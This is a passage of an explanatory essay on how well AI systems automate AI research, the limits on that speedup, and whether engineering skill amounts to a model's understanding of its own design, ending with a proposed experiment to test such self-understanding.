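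Evidence on how well AI systems do research on their own is mixed. According to recent reports from AI companies, models are generally better than people at making a program or a training method more efficient, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues also mention one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

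AI may speed up only some parts of research. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but hard to check whether a new language model design will be better after months of training. If a component already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the remaining steps slow it down. They also consider whether models might become much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other valuable work, which is an example of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle.

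### Engineering skill or self-understanding

None of these measurements tests whether a model understands its own design. An engineer can use a model to write code eight times as fast without either of them learning how the model works. A model that makes a training method more efficient shows that it knows something about how to train models, which is useful for building a successor. But it can know this without understanding how the trained models work, much as a breeder can produce faster racehorses without understanding their physiology.

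Debugging comes closer to self-understanding, because finding out why a model is bad at something often requires knowing how its parts work together. Models' poor results on complex debugging might mean that they don't yet understand systems like themselves very well. But they might also fail for ordinary reasons, such as losing track of a long task. The same tests would also be hard for a model that knew nothing about AI.

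A model that understood itself well enough to predict reliably which changes to its design would work could make many of its developer's experiments unnecessary. This might save a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing on final training runs of released models, and the rest on other work, including experiments.

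Researchers could test this ability by giving a model its own weights and training records, along with ten proposed changes to its design, and asking it to predict how much each change would improve its scores. Experienced engineers would make the same predictions from the same information. The researchers would then train all ten versions and compare both sets of predictions with the results. If the model predicted the results no better than chance, its skill at writing code would not amount to self-understanding. If it beat the engineers, and more capable models did so by a wider margin, that would be evidence that self-understanding grows with intelligence.
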